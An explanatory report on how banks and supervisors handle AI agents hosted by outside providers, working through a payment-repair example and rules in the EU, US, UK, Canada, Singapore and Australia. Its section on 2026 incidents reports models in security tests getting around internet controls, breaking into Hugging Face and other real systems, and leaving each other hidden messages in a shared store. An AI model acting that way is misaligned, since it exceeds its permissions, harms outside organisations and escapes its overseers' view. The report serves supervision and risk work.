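# Supervising AI agents that run on a provider's infrastructure and act on a firm's own systems

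## What a provider-hosted agent is and how outsourcing supervision works

A hosted agent is an AI system that runs on a provider's infrastructure, where it plans multi-step work and carries it out on another firm's systems. A bank might use one to chase missing documents, reconcile accounts or repair failed payments. The bank grants the agent access, and the results go into the bank's own records. Supervisors have long had rules on outsourcing, which have since widened into rules on third-party risk management, the process by which a bank assesses, contracts with, monitors and leaves outside providers. Supervisors are now applying these rules to agents. For example, OSFI's *Generative and Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin from the Canadian banking supervisor, builds on guidelines already in force, including one on third-party risk.

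Most financial firms still use agents cautiously. For the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 196 firms, of which 105 answered detailed questions about agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reported that 80% of those 105 had deployed agents, but only 2% had deployed any with broad autonomy. No more than 9% used agents for sensitive work such as initiating payments, or expected to within the coming year. The 80% figure includes coding and office assistants, the most common kinds, and does not separate provider-hosted agents from those a firm runs itself. Firms' dependence on outside suppliers is clearer, as third parties supplied 53% of the AI systems that firms rated highly material, up from 35% two years earlier.

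### One payment repair from start to finish

For example, an EU bank might have a hosted agent repair 2,000 failed payments each business day. The bank is the deploying firm, which buys the agent and grants it access. The agent provider runs the agent under a contract with the bank. It uses an AI model from another company, the model developer, and runs everything on a third company's cloud servers. The bank's customers, both people and businesses, are the account holders. The agent may release a repaired payment of up to €10,000 without anyone's approval.

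A small furniture maker tries to send €4,200 from its bank account to a timber supplier abroad but swaps two digits of the supplier's account number. The bank's payment system rejects the number and sends the case to the agent provider, with a reference, the reason for the failure and a standing instruction for repairing this type of payment.

The provider's software passes all of this to the model, along with a list of permitted operations. The model only produces text. It replies with a proposed next step, such as fetching the full payment record, and the provider's software carries out that step by calling the bank's system. To gain access, the software presents a delegated credential, which is a key, token or account that lets the agent act with authority granted by the deploying firm. The bank's system checks the credential and returns the record, the software passes the record to the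 model, and the model proposes another step. A typical case takes about 15 such calls. The agent might look up the furniture maker's earlier payments to the same supplier, find the correct number there, compare the names and confirm that the sanctions check came back clear.

In its last calls, the agent overwrites the account number in the bank's payment record and releases the payment. Since €4,200 is under the limit, no employee looks at the case before the money leaves. The agent then sends the bank a short report, and the provider stores a run record of the instructions, model version, system calls, results and approvals for that task.

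| Step | Computers involved | What the bank can see | What the agent provider can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task arrives | The bank's, then the cloud company's | The case it sent | The case, with any account holder data in it |
| The model plans | The cloud company's | Nothing directly | The text that goes to the model and the reply |
| The agent calls the bank | The cloud company's and the bank's | Each call, its time and the credential behind it | Each call and the bank's answer |
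| The payment changes | The bank's | The old and new account numbers, and the release | Whatever the bank's system sends back |
| The result returns | The cloud company's, then the bank's | The agent's report | The report and the whole run record |

The bank can tell from its own logs that the account number changed at 10:42 and which credential made the change. To find out why the agent chose that number, it needs the run record, which the provider holds. What the model developer and the cloud company can see depends on their contracts with the provider, to which the bank is not a party. In the illustration, 2,000 cases produce about 30,000 calls a day, far more than a team could read one by one. If every payment were at the limit, the agent could release €20 million a day with no human decision.

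Anthropic's Claude Managed Agents, a service already on sale, works in much the same way. According to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces*, clients define the task, the tools and the limits, and Anthropic runs the agent on its own infrastructure. The service logs every model call, tool call and result, so that someone can later reconstruct the whole run. Anthropic is both the agent provider and the developer of the Claude models. It keeps access tokens in a vault outside the environment where the agent's code runs, and a separate program fetches the token and makes the call. The agent never handles the tokens, so it cannot leak them, but the provider still holds them.

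The boundary between the provider's systems and the client's can also vary with how the agent is set up. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes options for running the agent's working environment on other companies' machines, and for connecting the agent to services inside a client's private network without exposing those services to the public internet. A supervisor has to establish where the boundary lies for each agent, because it can't be determined from the product's name.

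### How a hosted agent differs from other bought-in services

Banks' usual methods of supervising providers work less well for a hosted agent because it chooses its own actions, its provider can change it remotely, and its actions can look like the bank's own. Each difference is easiest to see by comparing the agent with a service that banks already know how to supervise.

Much bank software already runs on a provider's computers. A hosted program that validates account numbers does only that, following fixed steps set by its programmers, so the bank can test it and expect the same behaviour until the next release. The payment agent instead has a goal and a set of permitted operations. The model selects the operations, their order and the values to use based on how it interprets the case. In the illustration, the agent could copy the account number of a different supplier with a similar name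 while using a valid credential and staying within every technical limit. A supervisor can learn from a list of the agent's access rights which actions are possible, but can predict little about which ones it will take.

When a bank rents a cloud server, the cloud company maintains the machine, while the bank installs the programs and chooses when to update them. With a hosted agent, the provider makes those choices. It can reword the instructions around the model, add a tool or switch to a newer model overnight, and the bank's staff may not notice. OSFI warns that updates to prompts, models, data sources, tools or third-party services can change an AI system's behaviour in unintended ways. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft, adds that a deployment can outgrow its bounds "without any explicit institutional decision", but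 it does not measure how often this happens. Providers of ordinary hosted software also update it remotely, but they can usually list the functions they changed, whereas nobody can list in advance every case that a new model will handle differently.

A bank can keep more of this control if it buys less. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* contrasts the hosted service with direct access to the model, which suits clients who want to build the agent's working loop themselves. A bank that does so controls the instructions, the tools and the records, and depends on the outside company for the model. Some banks have gone a long way in this direction: Hsu and colleagues cite BNY, an American bank, which reports that 20,000 employees are building agents on its Eliza platform. (They call an agent built on such a platform "hosted" even when the platform belongs to the bank, a different use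 of the word.)

A provider-hosted agent is most like a contractor's employee who comes in to repair payments, because both exercise judgement inside the bank's systems. But the employee has a name, a login and an employer, and if a payment goes astray, a manager can ask her why she acted as she did. An agent that uses a shared account or a staff member's login leaves log entries that look just like the staff's own. OSFI lists shared and inherited credentials among the key risks because they "undermine accountability".

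A separate login for the agent shows that the agent acted, but not whose decision the action was, since the bank wrote the instruction, the provider wrote the surrounding software and the model developer trained the model. According to *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026), agent identity in regulated finance is therefore a problem of attributing decisions, with legal consequences, as well as one of authorising access. In the paper's example, an agent delegates a search to a second agent, whose answer then influences a credit decision. A bank knows which provider to contact about its agent, but outside any contract even the operator may be unknown. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes planting a traceable marker in an agent's path so that the company hosting the model can find the account behind it.

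### From outsourcing to third-party risk

The Joint Forum, which brought together the global committees of banking, securities and insurance supervisors, issued early international guidance in 2005. *Outsourcing in Financial Services* set out nine principles, seven for firms and two for regulators. It defined outsourcing as the continuing use of a third party for activities that the firm would normally undertake itself, "now or in the future". The definition excluded purchasing, which meant buying goods or services without transferring the firm's non-public information about its clients or business. The payment agent in the illustration would count as outsourcing on this test, because repairing payments is work a bank normally does and the agent reads account holders' details.

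The definition fits less well when a bank buys a service it has never performed itself. Suppose the illustrative bank also had the agent check every outgoing payment overnight for signs of error, a job no employee ever had. One could argue either way about whether a bank would "normally" do that. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banking supervision, removed this difficulty in its *Principles for the sound management of third-party risk* (2025). Its 12 principles, nine for banks and three for supervisors, replaced the 2005 paper for the banking sector. They cover any formal arrangement in which an outside party provides services, activities, functions, processes or tasks to a bank, of which outsourcing is now only one kind. They are technology-neutral, so they cover agents without needing to name them. The principles are guidance for large internationally active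 banks, meant to apply in proportion to size and risk, and the binding duties come from national and EU rules.

The definition still covers only the bank's arrangement with the agent provider. In the illustration, the model developer and the cloud company are nth parties, companies further down the provider's supply chain with which the bank has no contract of its own. The committee sets separate expectations for the provider's dealings with them, and these are strictest when an nth party is essential to a critical service. A critical service is one whose failure could seriously impair the bank's viability, critical operations or legal compliance. The provider should then pass the obligations it owes the bank down the chain, and the bank should have a right to information about the nth party. If payment repair were critical, the model developer could count as essential, because the agent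 cannot plan a repair without its model. Other banks may depend on the same developer, and the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) lists common technologies and providers among the ways AI is deepening links across the financial system.

The committee organized the guidance for banks by the stages of an arrangement: risk assessment, due diligence, contracting, onboarding and ongoing monitoring, and termination. In the risk assessment, the bank examines the service. For the payment agent, it would ask what happens if 2,000 failed payments a day go unrepaired, or if some of them go to the wrong account. During due diligence, it examines the provider's controls, its finances and how well it manages its own suppliers. The contract covers matters such as access to information, audit, the location of data and the conditions for leaving. At onboarding, the bank makes sure that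 the provider understands its policies and systems, and enters the arrangement in its register, the inventory of third-party arrangements that supervisors can ask to see. Monitoring continues for as long as the service does. For termination, the bank needs a tested exit plan that covers both a sudden and a planned end.

These stages need not run in order. The bank should return to its risk assessment after an incident during monitoring or a major change at the provider. The committee gives the introduction of new technology as one example of a major change, but sets no test for whether a new model version is one. If every version counted, a bank whose provider updated its model each month would be redoing its assessment almost constantly. But if no version counted, the bank could end up supervising an agent quite different from the one it assessed.

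### Responsibility stays with the bank

Using a provider does not reduce the bank's responsibility for the work. The Joint Forum wrote in 2005 that outsourcing must not diminish a firm's ability to meet its obligations to customers and regulators, and that the board remains responsible. Twenty years later the Basel Committee wrote that the use of providers should not diminish the responsibility itself or hinder supervision. If the agent in the illustration sends the furniture maker's €4,200 to a stranger, the bank has to answer to the account holder and to its supervisor, whether the fault lay in the bank's own instruction, the provider's software or the model. The bank may recover the money from the provider later if the contract allows.

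The Basel Committee accepts "shared responsibility", a phrase familiar from cloud contracts, as a way of dividing tasks, but the division does not change who answers for the outcome. The committee says shared responsibility "does not abrogate" the board's ultimate responsibility for overseeing third-party risk. During due diligence the bank should establish how it and the provider will split security, resilience and technical settings such as access controls. In the illustration, the provider might guard the stored credential and repair flaws in its software, while the bank sets the €10,000 limit and decides which systems the credential opens. The bank must then monitor both its own controls and the provider's performance.

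All of this assumes that the bank understands the service well enough to oversee it. Goss, Ilyasov and colleagues at Deloitte, a consultancy that advises banks on such matters, write that banks using third-party agents often cannot see model updates, how the agent's memory works or how it decides to use tools. In the UK survey, only 24% of firms said they had a deep understanding of their third-party AI systems, and 81% relied mainly on suppliers' assurances, according to 凤凰网财经's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The sample was small, and the roughly 100 firms were describing themselves, though they had little reason to tell their own regulator that they understood less than they did.

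## Deciding which rules apply and how critical the agent is

Before a hosted agent starts work, the bank has to decide whether its third-party rules cover the arrangement and whether the agent supports a critical service. The second decision usually makes more difference, because an ordinary arrangement may need little more than a register entry and a periodic review, while a critical one requires stricter contract terms, a tested exit plan and often a notice to the supervisor. The bank makes both decisions itself, so a supervisor should ask to see the reasoning as well as the result.

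### Four questions in order

A bank can work through the rules in this order:

1. Does it have an arrangement with a provider?
2. Do the local rules class the arrangement as a technology service?
3. Does the agent support a critical service?
4. What must the bank enter in its register, and what must it tell its supervisor?

The third-party guidance that the three US federal banking agencies issued in 2023 covers any business arrangement with another entity, "by contract or otherwise", so even a free trial without a negotiated contract can count. The bank also has to identify which company the arrangement is with. A software company may sell an agent under its own brand while another company, with which the bank has never dealt, runs it. The company running the agent is then an nth party.

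The technology question matters most in the EU, where the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has set separate rules for technology services since January 2025. DORA covers digital and data services that a provider delivers through computer systems on an ongoing basis. An agent that repairs payments fits that definition because software does the repairing, even if the provider markets the service as outsourced payment repair. If the provider's staff repaired the payments by hand, the bank would follow the European Banking Authority's guidelines on outsourcing instead.

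To decide whether an agent is critical, the bank should ask what happens if it stops and what happens if it keeps running but does the work badly. Banks have more practice with outages, which they plan for by working out how many hours they can manage without a system. DORA's definition of a "critical or important function" covers defective performance as well as interruption, and for an agent the defects may be the greater danger. Staff notice an outage within minutes, but a wrong account number looks like any other, so they don't notice it until somebody complains.

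The OCC (2026), which supervises national banks in the US, suggests similar tests in a framework it published for its examiners in November. It would classify an agent by its potential consequences, how much decision-making the bank has handed over and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. A simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could present more risk than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts. The framework calls AI "super intelligence", the US administration's new name for it. A summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), lists further factors, including whether anyone can reverse the agent's actions, how sensitive its data are and how broad its permissions are.

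### Classifying the payment agent

In the illustration, DORA applies because the EU bank has a contract with the agent provider and the provider delivers a digital service continuously. It is harder to determine how critical the agent is.

Suppose an employee needs ten minutes to repair a payment by hand. Replacing the agent for one day would then take 333 hours of work, or about 45 people. If the bank has kept ten people who know the job, they can repair 450 payments that day. The other 1,550 must wait until the next day, when another 2,000 arrive. A large bank could probably tolerate that for a few days, since nearly all of its payments need no repair.

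Now suppose the agent keeps running but sends 1% of the payments to the wrong account. If nobody noticed for 20 business days, it would misdirect 400 payments averaging €3,000 each, or €1.2 million in total. A large bank could absorb that loss too, but 400 account holders would be angry.

The better reason to call the agent critical is that it can change account numbers in the live payment system and release up to €20 million a day with no human decision. After a bad update, the bank might have to suspend outgoing payments while it worked out which ones were sound. Payments are among a bank's core activities, and the law requires it to carry them out correctly. The bank therefore records that the agent supports a critical function.

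The answer could differ if the agent only proposed corrections and an employee released every payment, but the employee would need time to check each one. One person approving 2,000 cases in a 7.5-hour day would have 13.5 seconds for each.

Some banks will be tempted to classify an agent as less critical than it is, because a lower classification means less work and an easier negotiation with the provider. A supervisor can test the classification by asking the bank what would change it. If the bank says that raising the €10,000 limit to €50,000 would make the agent critical, it should be able to explain why €10,000 does not.

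The following example entry uses invented details. The upper rows are a shortened version of what the EU's standard register template requires, and the bank added the last four.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Contract | Standalone contract, signed 1 September 2026; 90 days' notice |
| Direct provider | The agent provider, with its legal entity identifier |
| Type of service | Software as a service |
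| Function supported | Payment services: repair and release of failed payments |
| Critical or important | Yes; assessed 14 August 2026 |
| Reason | The agent can alter account numbers and release money without approval |
| Data | Account holders' names, account numbers and payment histories; stored in Ireland |
| Companies further down the chain | The model developer and the cloud company |
| Target time for recovery | One business day |
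| Ease of replacement | Difficult; staff can take over part of the work |
| Exit plan | Yes |
| Agent's authority (added) | May release repaired payments of up to €10,000 |
| Access (added) | One dedicated credential, for the payment system only |
| Model (added) | Name and version, with the date of the last change |
| Owner (added) | Head of payment operations |

The template's list of service types has no entry for an AI agent, so "software as a service" is the nearest fit. A supervisor who read only the standard fields could not distinguish this agent from a hosted program that validates account numbers. The added rows show the difference, and they fit the OCC framework, which according to Morrison Foerster suggests that a bank's inventory could link an agent's permitted actions to its owner, origin and degree of autonomy.

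The classification also determines how much of the supply chain the bank must record in its register. The EU template requires firms to list subcontractors only where they underpin a service that supports a critical or important function. If the bank had classed the agent as ordinary, it could have left the model developer out of the register, and a supervisor comparing registers would not have seen that several banks relied on that developer.

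Under DORA, the bank must tell its supervisor in good time about a planned contract that supports a critical or important function, and must also tell it if a function becomes critical later. The bank must report on its new technology arrangements once a year and produce the full register whenever the supervisor asks. DORA also prescribes contract terms, which the bank deals with when it negotiates with the provider.

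### Binding rules and guidance in six jurisdictions

A supervisor can penalise a bank directly for breaking a binding rule. Guidance describes what the supervisor regards as good practice, and if the supervisor wants to force a change, it relies on a broader legal duty. The table separates binding rules from guidance as of early December 2026. The binding rules listed, like the Basel principles, cover AI agents without naming them.

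| Jurisdiction | Binding | Guidance | Registering and notifying |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | Duty to run a bank safely and soundly; Bank Service Company Act | 2023 third-party guidance; OCC examiner framework | The Act requires notice of certain service contracts within 30 days |
| EU | DORA | Guidelines from the EU's financial supervisors | Full register; yearly report; notice of planned critical contracts |
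| UK | Rulebooks of the two main regulators | Supervisory statement SS2/21; FCA page on agents | Notice before a bank enters or significantly changes a material outsourcing |
| Canada | General banking law | Guidelines B-10, B-13 and E-21; July 2026 bulletin on AI | The bulletin adds no duty to notify |
| Singapore | Outsourcing notices 658 and 1121 | AI guidelines; proposed third-party guidelines | The proposal would require a register twice a year |
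| Australia | Standard CPS 230 | Accompanying practice guide | Yearly register of material providers; notice within 20 business days of a critical contract |

The US position is the hardest to follow. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their 15-year-old guidance on model risk, the harm that can come from decisions based on a model's output. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that turns data into estimates, such as credit scores. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Under the same footnote, banks should still use their own risk management to determine suitable controls for any tools the guidance leaves out.

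A US bank with the payment agent would therefore not validate it as a model under SR 26-2. If the agent consulted a conventional fraud score before releasing a payment, the scoring model would remain in scope. The exclusion has limited effect, partly because SR 26-2 is not enforceable even for the models it covers. Supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act on legal violations or on unsafe practices that stem from poor management of model risk. The 2023 third-party guidance, which covers an agent bought from a provider, also has no similar exclusion.

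The OCC's November framework fills part of the gap, but only for examiners. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it or intend it to create new requirements. But examiners may use it to decide what to ask. It suggests that some principles of model risk management could be instructive for agents, so an examiner may raise those principles even though SR 26-2 does not apply them to agents.

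In April the OCC also said that the three agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including agents. By early December there was no public sign of it. Such a request gathers opinions and imposes no rules (The Financial Express, *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*), so a US bank has little reason to wait for it.

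The UK also combines binding rules with softer expectations. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, defines a material outsourcing as one whose weakness or failure would cast serious doubt on whether the firm still met its basic conditions for authorisation or the PRA's fundamental rules. That is a demanding test, and a bank might argue that payment repair alone does not meet it. In December 2024 the PRA consulted on extending registers and notifications from outsourcing to all material third-party arrangements, so a UK bank should check which version of the rules is in force before deciding it has nothing to report.

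The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat their customers, added *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) in November. According to Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026), the FCA holds both the firm and its senior managers responsible for bought-in AI. A firm should be able to show that it understands how much autonomy the system has, what risks it creates and which controls would work in real time and under stress. For the payment agent, that means somebody at the bank must be able to explain how to stop it during a working day without asking the provider.

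Canada's bulletin is worded more mildly, mostly listing measures that institutions "can consider", but it goes further than the US guidance in two ways. OSFI suggests that banks map their internal and external AI dependencies to their critical operations, which amounts to doing the third step of the procedure for every AI system at once. It also refers banks to its model risk guideline for AI in general, without excluding agents.

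Singapore has gone furthest in writing guidance specifically for AI. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, reports that the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued guidelines on AI risk management on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and explicitly cover AI agents. According to the tracker, the parts on oversight and risk management systems take effect on 7 October 2027, and the controls over an AI system's life cycle take effect on 7 October 2028. A bank should confirm both dates with MAS before planning around them.

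Under a November 2025 draft of the guidelines, firms would have kept an inventory of their AI and assessed each use by its impact, its complexity and the firm's reliance on it, according to Fintech News Singapore. The OCC, by contrast, plays down technical sophistication, so a complex research assistant that touches no account might score higher in Singapore than in the US. The payment agent would score high under either approach.

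In March 2026, MAS separately proposed replacing its outsourcing guidelines with guidelines for all third-party services. CMS's *MAS Consultations on Third Party Risk Management & Updated Operational Risk Management Guidelines* explains that the register would include at least material arrangements and, where possible, material subcontractors. The binding outsourcing notices for banks would stay in force. MAS would give firms six months to adjust after it issues the new guidelines.

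Australia gives banks the least discretion over whether to treat payments as critical. CPS 230, a binding standard in force since July 2025, lists payments among the operations a bank must treat as critical unless it can justify doing otherwise. A provider is material if the bank relies on it for a critical operation or if it exposes the bank to material operational risk. An Australian bank using the payment agent would therefore need good reasons to leave the agent's provider off its list of material providers.

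### Four hard cases

An agent that the bank buys directly is the easiest arrangement to identify, but its classification can go out of date without a new contract. For example, the bank might buy an agent that reads failed payments and explains the fault to staff, and reasonably enter it in the register as non-critical. Six months later a manager gives the agent permission to correct the payments, and later to release them. The contract and provider are the same, but the function is now critical, and under DORA the bank must tell its supervisor. Procurement staff would probably miss the change because they bought nothing. The people who grant access are better placed to catch it, so the bank could require a fresh assessment whenever anyone widens an agent's permissions.

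An existing software supplier can also add an agent to a product the bank already uses. Suppose the bank has licensed the same payment software for eight years, and the spring release includes an agent, run by another company, that repairs failed payments. The service now depends on an agent provider and a model developer that the bank has never assessed, and the agent may inherit whatever access the software had. A hurried employee may assume that nothing needs doing because the bank already has a contract and a register entry. The bank should treat the release as a major change, keep the feature off until it has reassessed the service, and update the register entry. It can do this only if it knows about the change, which is why OSFI suggests obliging third parties to disclose whether and how they use AI in their services.

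How closely the bank must then supervise the supplier's subcontractors is contested. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Third Party Risk Management Observations and Recommendations for Federal Banking Agencies* (2026), which the US trade group wrote with three other industry bodies, argues that banks should check how the supplier manages its subcontractors but should not have to supervise those companies directly. It adds that a bank would sometimes face legal obstacles even in asking to see the contracts between the supplier and its subcontractors. That is a fair limit on what the bank can do with the agent provider, but the bank can still test the agent's work in its own systems or refuse to switch it on.

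In the third case, an employee switches on an agent without approval. Say someone in the payments team signs up for one online, accepts the provider's standard terms and connects it using her own login. The bank is responsible for what the agent does on its systems, so for supervision it hardly matters whether her click bound the bank, which lawyers might dispute. The bank should first cut off the agent's access, then find out which records it read or changed, and only then decide whether to approve and register it or ban it. Any register entry should give the date the agent actually started, not the date the bank discovered it.

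The register will not show such an agent, because the bank compiles it from arrangements it knows about. The bank is more likely to find the agent through access logs, expense claims or unusual traffic to AI companies. OSFI advises banks to prohibit the use of sensitive data in unapproved AI tools and to treat agents as controlled technology assets. A prohibition helps less if approval takes nine months, because staff facing 2,000 failed payments will be tempted to use an unapproved tool.

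Finally, an account holder may hire the agent. The furniture maker could give an agent access to its bank account to pay suppliers. The agent provider works for the furniture maker and has no arrangement with the bank, so the answer to the first question is no. The bank doesn't enter the provider in its register and has no contractual right to inspect it. EU payment law already allows a similar arrangement, in which a licensed company starts payments for an account holder without a contract with the bank.

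The bank still has to supervise what comes in through its own channels. Albu reports that the FCA wants firms to work out how they would know they were dealing with an agent, what the account holder had consented to and what the agent may do. The FCA also asks firms to consider whether they should accept agent-instructed payments at all. The agent provider may need its own authorisation, because the FCA does not accept that a business escapes regulation by calling itself a technology company. If the bank recommended the agent to its account holders under a partnership with the provider, or signed an agreement giving the provider special access, it would then have an arrangement of its own to classify. Liability for losses when such an agent pays the wrong person is a separate question.

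### Whether existing guidance is enough

Regulators have mostly applied existing rules to agents instead of writing new ones, and in the US there is disagreement about whether this is wise. The Consumer Bankers Association and its partners, drawing on a roundtable of banks, technology companies and current and former officials, call the 2023 third-party guidance a strong foundation and see no need for large-scale revision. They mainly argue that the guidance adjusts oversight to the risk of each relationship, so it can cover new technology without a rewrite. In their view, the problem is how examiners apply it. Expectations differ between agencies, regions and even individual examiners, and some examiners treat broad principles as a checklist. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025) had made a similar complaint about AI suppliers the year before.

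The trade groups also want supervisors to put less weight on documents that banks produce before deployment and more on continuous monitoring, with "circuit breakers" to contain a failure. This would suit hosted agents, since a provider can change an agent the day after the bank finishes its checks. The trade groups' members would also benefit, and companies that sell AI to banks, including Anthropic, took part in the roundtable.

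Some of the banks' comments at the roundtable count against leaving the guidance as it is. They valued its detail because they could point to the text when a provider was reluctant to hand over information. One participant cited the exclusion of agents from the model risk guidance as the kind of change that could damage third-party risk management. In *The Mythos Moment and What It Means for Banking*, the Consumer Bankers Association explains that banks have largely managed AI under two frameworks, one for model risk and one for third parties. With agents outside the model risk guidance, a bank has less official text to quote to an agent provider that won't explain how it tests a new model.

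Patrick Harker, who formerly led the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already have tools to make sure these systems operate safely, even though recent federal guidance stopped short of rules. The text of SR 26-2 supports this argument because it preserves supervisors' power to act on unsafe practices. It is less certain whether examiners feel free to use that power. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October 2026 the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to scrap recent policies that raise the bar for criticising banks. The senator warned that the policies could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI-related risks.

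State attorneys general see AI as a threat to the financial system and want Congress to reverse the direction of the federal agencies, which had spent the year placing agents outside their guidance (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*). Their concern is easy to understand, since the guidance that excludes agents is itself unenforceable. But they wrote in September, before the OCC gave its examiners a framework for agents. That framework answers part of their complaint by setting out what examiners should look for, though it still requires nothing of banks.

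Commentators disagree about what the agencies meant by the exclusion. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* attributes it to the speed of the technology, which would soon overtake any fixed framework, and says banks must still govern these tools. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* says bankers must now sort out the hard questions about agents on their own. Both can be right, because existing rules are enough to make a bank responsible for a hosted agent but are much less help in deciding how much checking is enough. A supervisor can ask why the payment agent may release €10,000 without anyone seeing it, and doesn't need a new law to do so.

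Supervisors should be particularly careful with the trade groups' request that agencies not criticise banks for failing to obtain information that dominant suppliers, including AI companies, don't make commercially available. It would be unfair to blame a bank for lacking information that no provider will give, but the bank still chooses how much authority to give an agent it can't examine. If the provider won't explain how it tests new model versions, the bank can still let the agent suggest repairs and have its staff release payments.

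## Checking the provider and testing the agent, before use and after each change

Once the bank has classed the payment agent as critical, it must check whether the provider is fit to run it and whether the agent does the work correctly. It needs both checks because a well-run company can sell an agent that handles foreign account numbers badly, and a start-up with six months of cash can sell an excellent one. The bank must repeat some of these checks when the provider changes the agent.

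### Checking the provider

The Basel Committee expects a bank to examine what the provider can deliver, what risks it brings, and how the benefits compare with the costs, including the risk of doing without the service. For a hosted agent, the bank can start with technical ability. It should ask for results on failed payments like its own, since a high score on a general AI benchmark is little evidence that the agent can handle swapped digits in account numbers. Hsu and colleagues consider a provider's product tests useful, but not a substitute for testing the agent as the bank has set it up. The bank should also ask who can reword the agent's instructions, whether a second person approves the change, and how quickly the provider can restore the previous version.

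The provider's finances matter as far as they could affect the service. An agent provider typically pays a model developer to use its model, and one payment repair can involve 15 or more requests to the model. If the developer raised its prices by half, the provider might have to absorb the cost, charge the bank more or switch to a cheaper model. A cheaper model could make more mistakes, so a provider's money problems may make the service worse well before the provider fails.

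The bank needs a list of every company that handles a case, including suppliers of smaller parts such as log storage, and the countries where they work. The provider should know how much notice each supplier must give before changing or withdrawing something. It should also be able to say whether it has ever run payment repairs on a second model.

Isolation between clients is harder to check from documents. The committee wants contracts to address the mixing of one client's information with another's, which can happen in several parts of an agent system, such as the agent's memory, its logs and any tools that clients share. The bank can ask the provider to set up two test clients, plant an invented account number in one and try to retrieve it through the other. Passing the test doesn't prove that the separation always holds, but a provider should have a good reason for refusing such a simple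 test.

The bank then asks whether the provider or the model developer uses account holders' details to train models, who can read those details, where they are stored, and for how long. A provider's promise not to train on the data doesn't bind the developer unless the developer has made the same promise to the provider. The bank may need the run record months later to explain a payment, so very short retention isn't always better.

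The last check covers the provider's track record of complaints, investigations and lawsuits, including those involving important companies further down its supply chain. In 2026 a bank also has to consider two sets of incidents at model developers.

### Agents that left their test environments

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit security flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, largely to find answers to their test tasks. OpenAI had meant many of these agents to work separately, but they found a way to leave each other messages in a shared software store. This matters for isolation between clients because the weak point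 was a component the agents all used.

According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI came forward five days later. OpenAI's account changed somewhat as it learned more. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said none of the models that attacked Hugging Face were intended for public release. In August, OpenAI wrote that an internal research model had driven the attack, but that agents running GPT-5.6 Sol had also reproduced an exploit and copied some private test data into a public dataset. It also disclosed that one of its teams had seen some of the messages and forbidden internet access in late May. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data or its products.

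OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations while attempting simulated break-ins. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed anything. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, dating from January, that its first search had missed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, where the testers had given a Claude model internet access on purpose.

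A bank can't use these tests to calculate an error rate for a commercial payment agent. The companies had told the models to attack something and switched off or reduced the usual safeguards, and Anthropic's runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. OpenAI found that running a model with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions could reduce its tendency to compromise infrastructure in these tests more than a hundredfold.

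But the payment agent doesn't run inside ChatGPT. Its provider wrote the software and instructions around the model, so the bank should ask which of the developer's protections still apply. Even if the filters that look for hacking do, they wouldn't stop the agent from paying the wrong timber supplier.

The incidents show that a developer's own testing can miss serious problems. Anthropic acknowledges that its checks before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. In July it described the cases as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, but by September it had concluded that the models had dismissed evidence that their targets were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. A bank that closed the matter after recording the July explanation would have the wrong explanation on file.

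The bank should also check what any outside review covered. OpenAI commissioned one from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations. According to Fortune (2026), it asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, although the agents' first message dated from May. A provider that reports no incidents may not have looked for any, so it's more useful to ask when it last searched its records for agents exceeding their permissions, and what it found, than whether it has had any incidents.

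### Testing in three stages

Acceptance testing is the testing a buyer does before using a system. The bank can first run the payment agent on past cases in a copy of its payment system. It can then run the agent alongside staff on live cases, without giving it authority to act, and finally let it release small payments.

For the replay, the bank takes failed payments that its staff have already repaired and compares the agent's answers with theirs. The copy must show the records as they stood on the day of each failure. If it contains the furniture maker's later payments to the timber supplier, the agent can look up the correct number and will seem better than it is. Staff also made mistakes, so somebody has to examine each disagreement before counting it against the agent.

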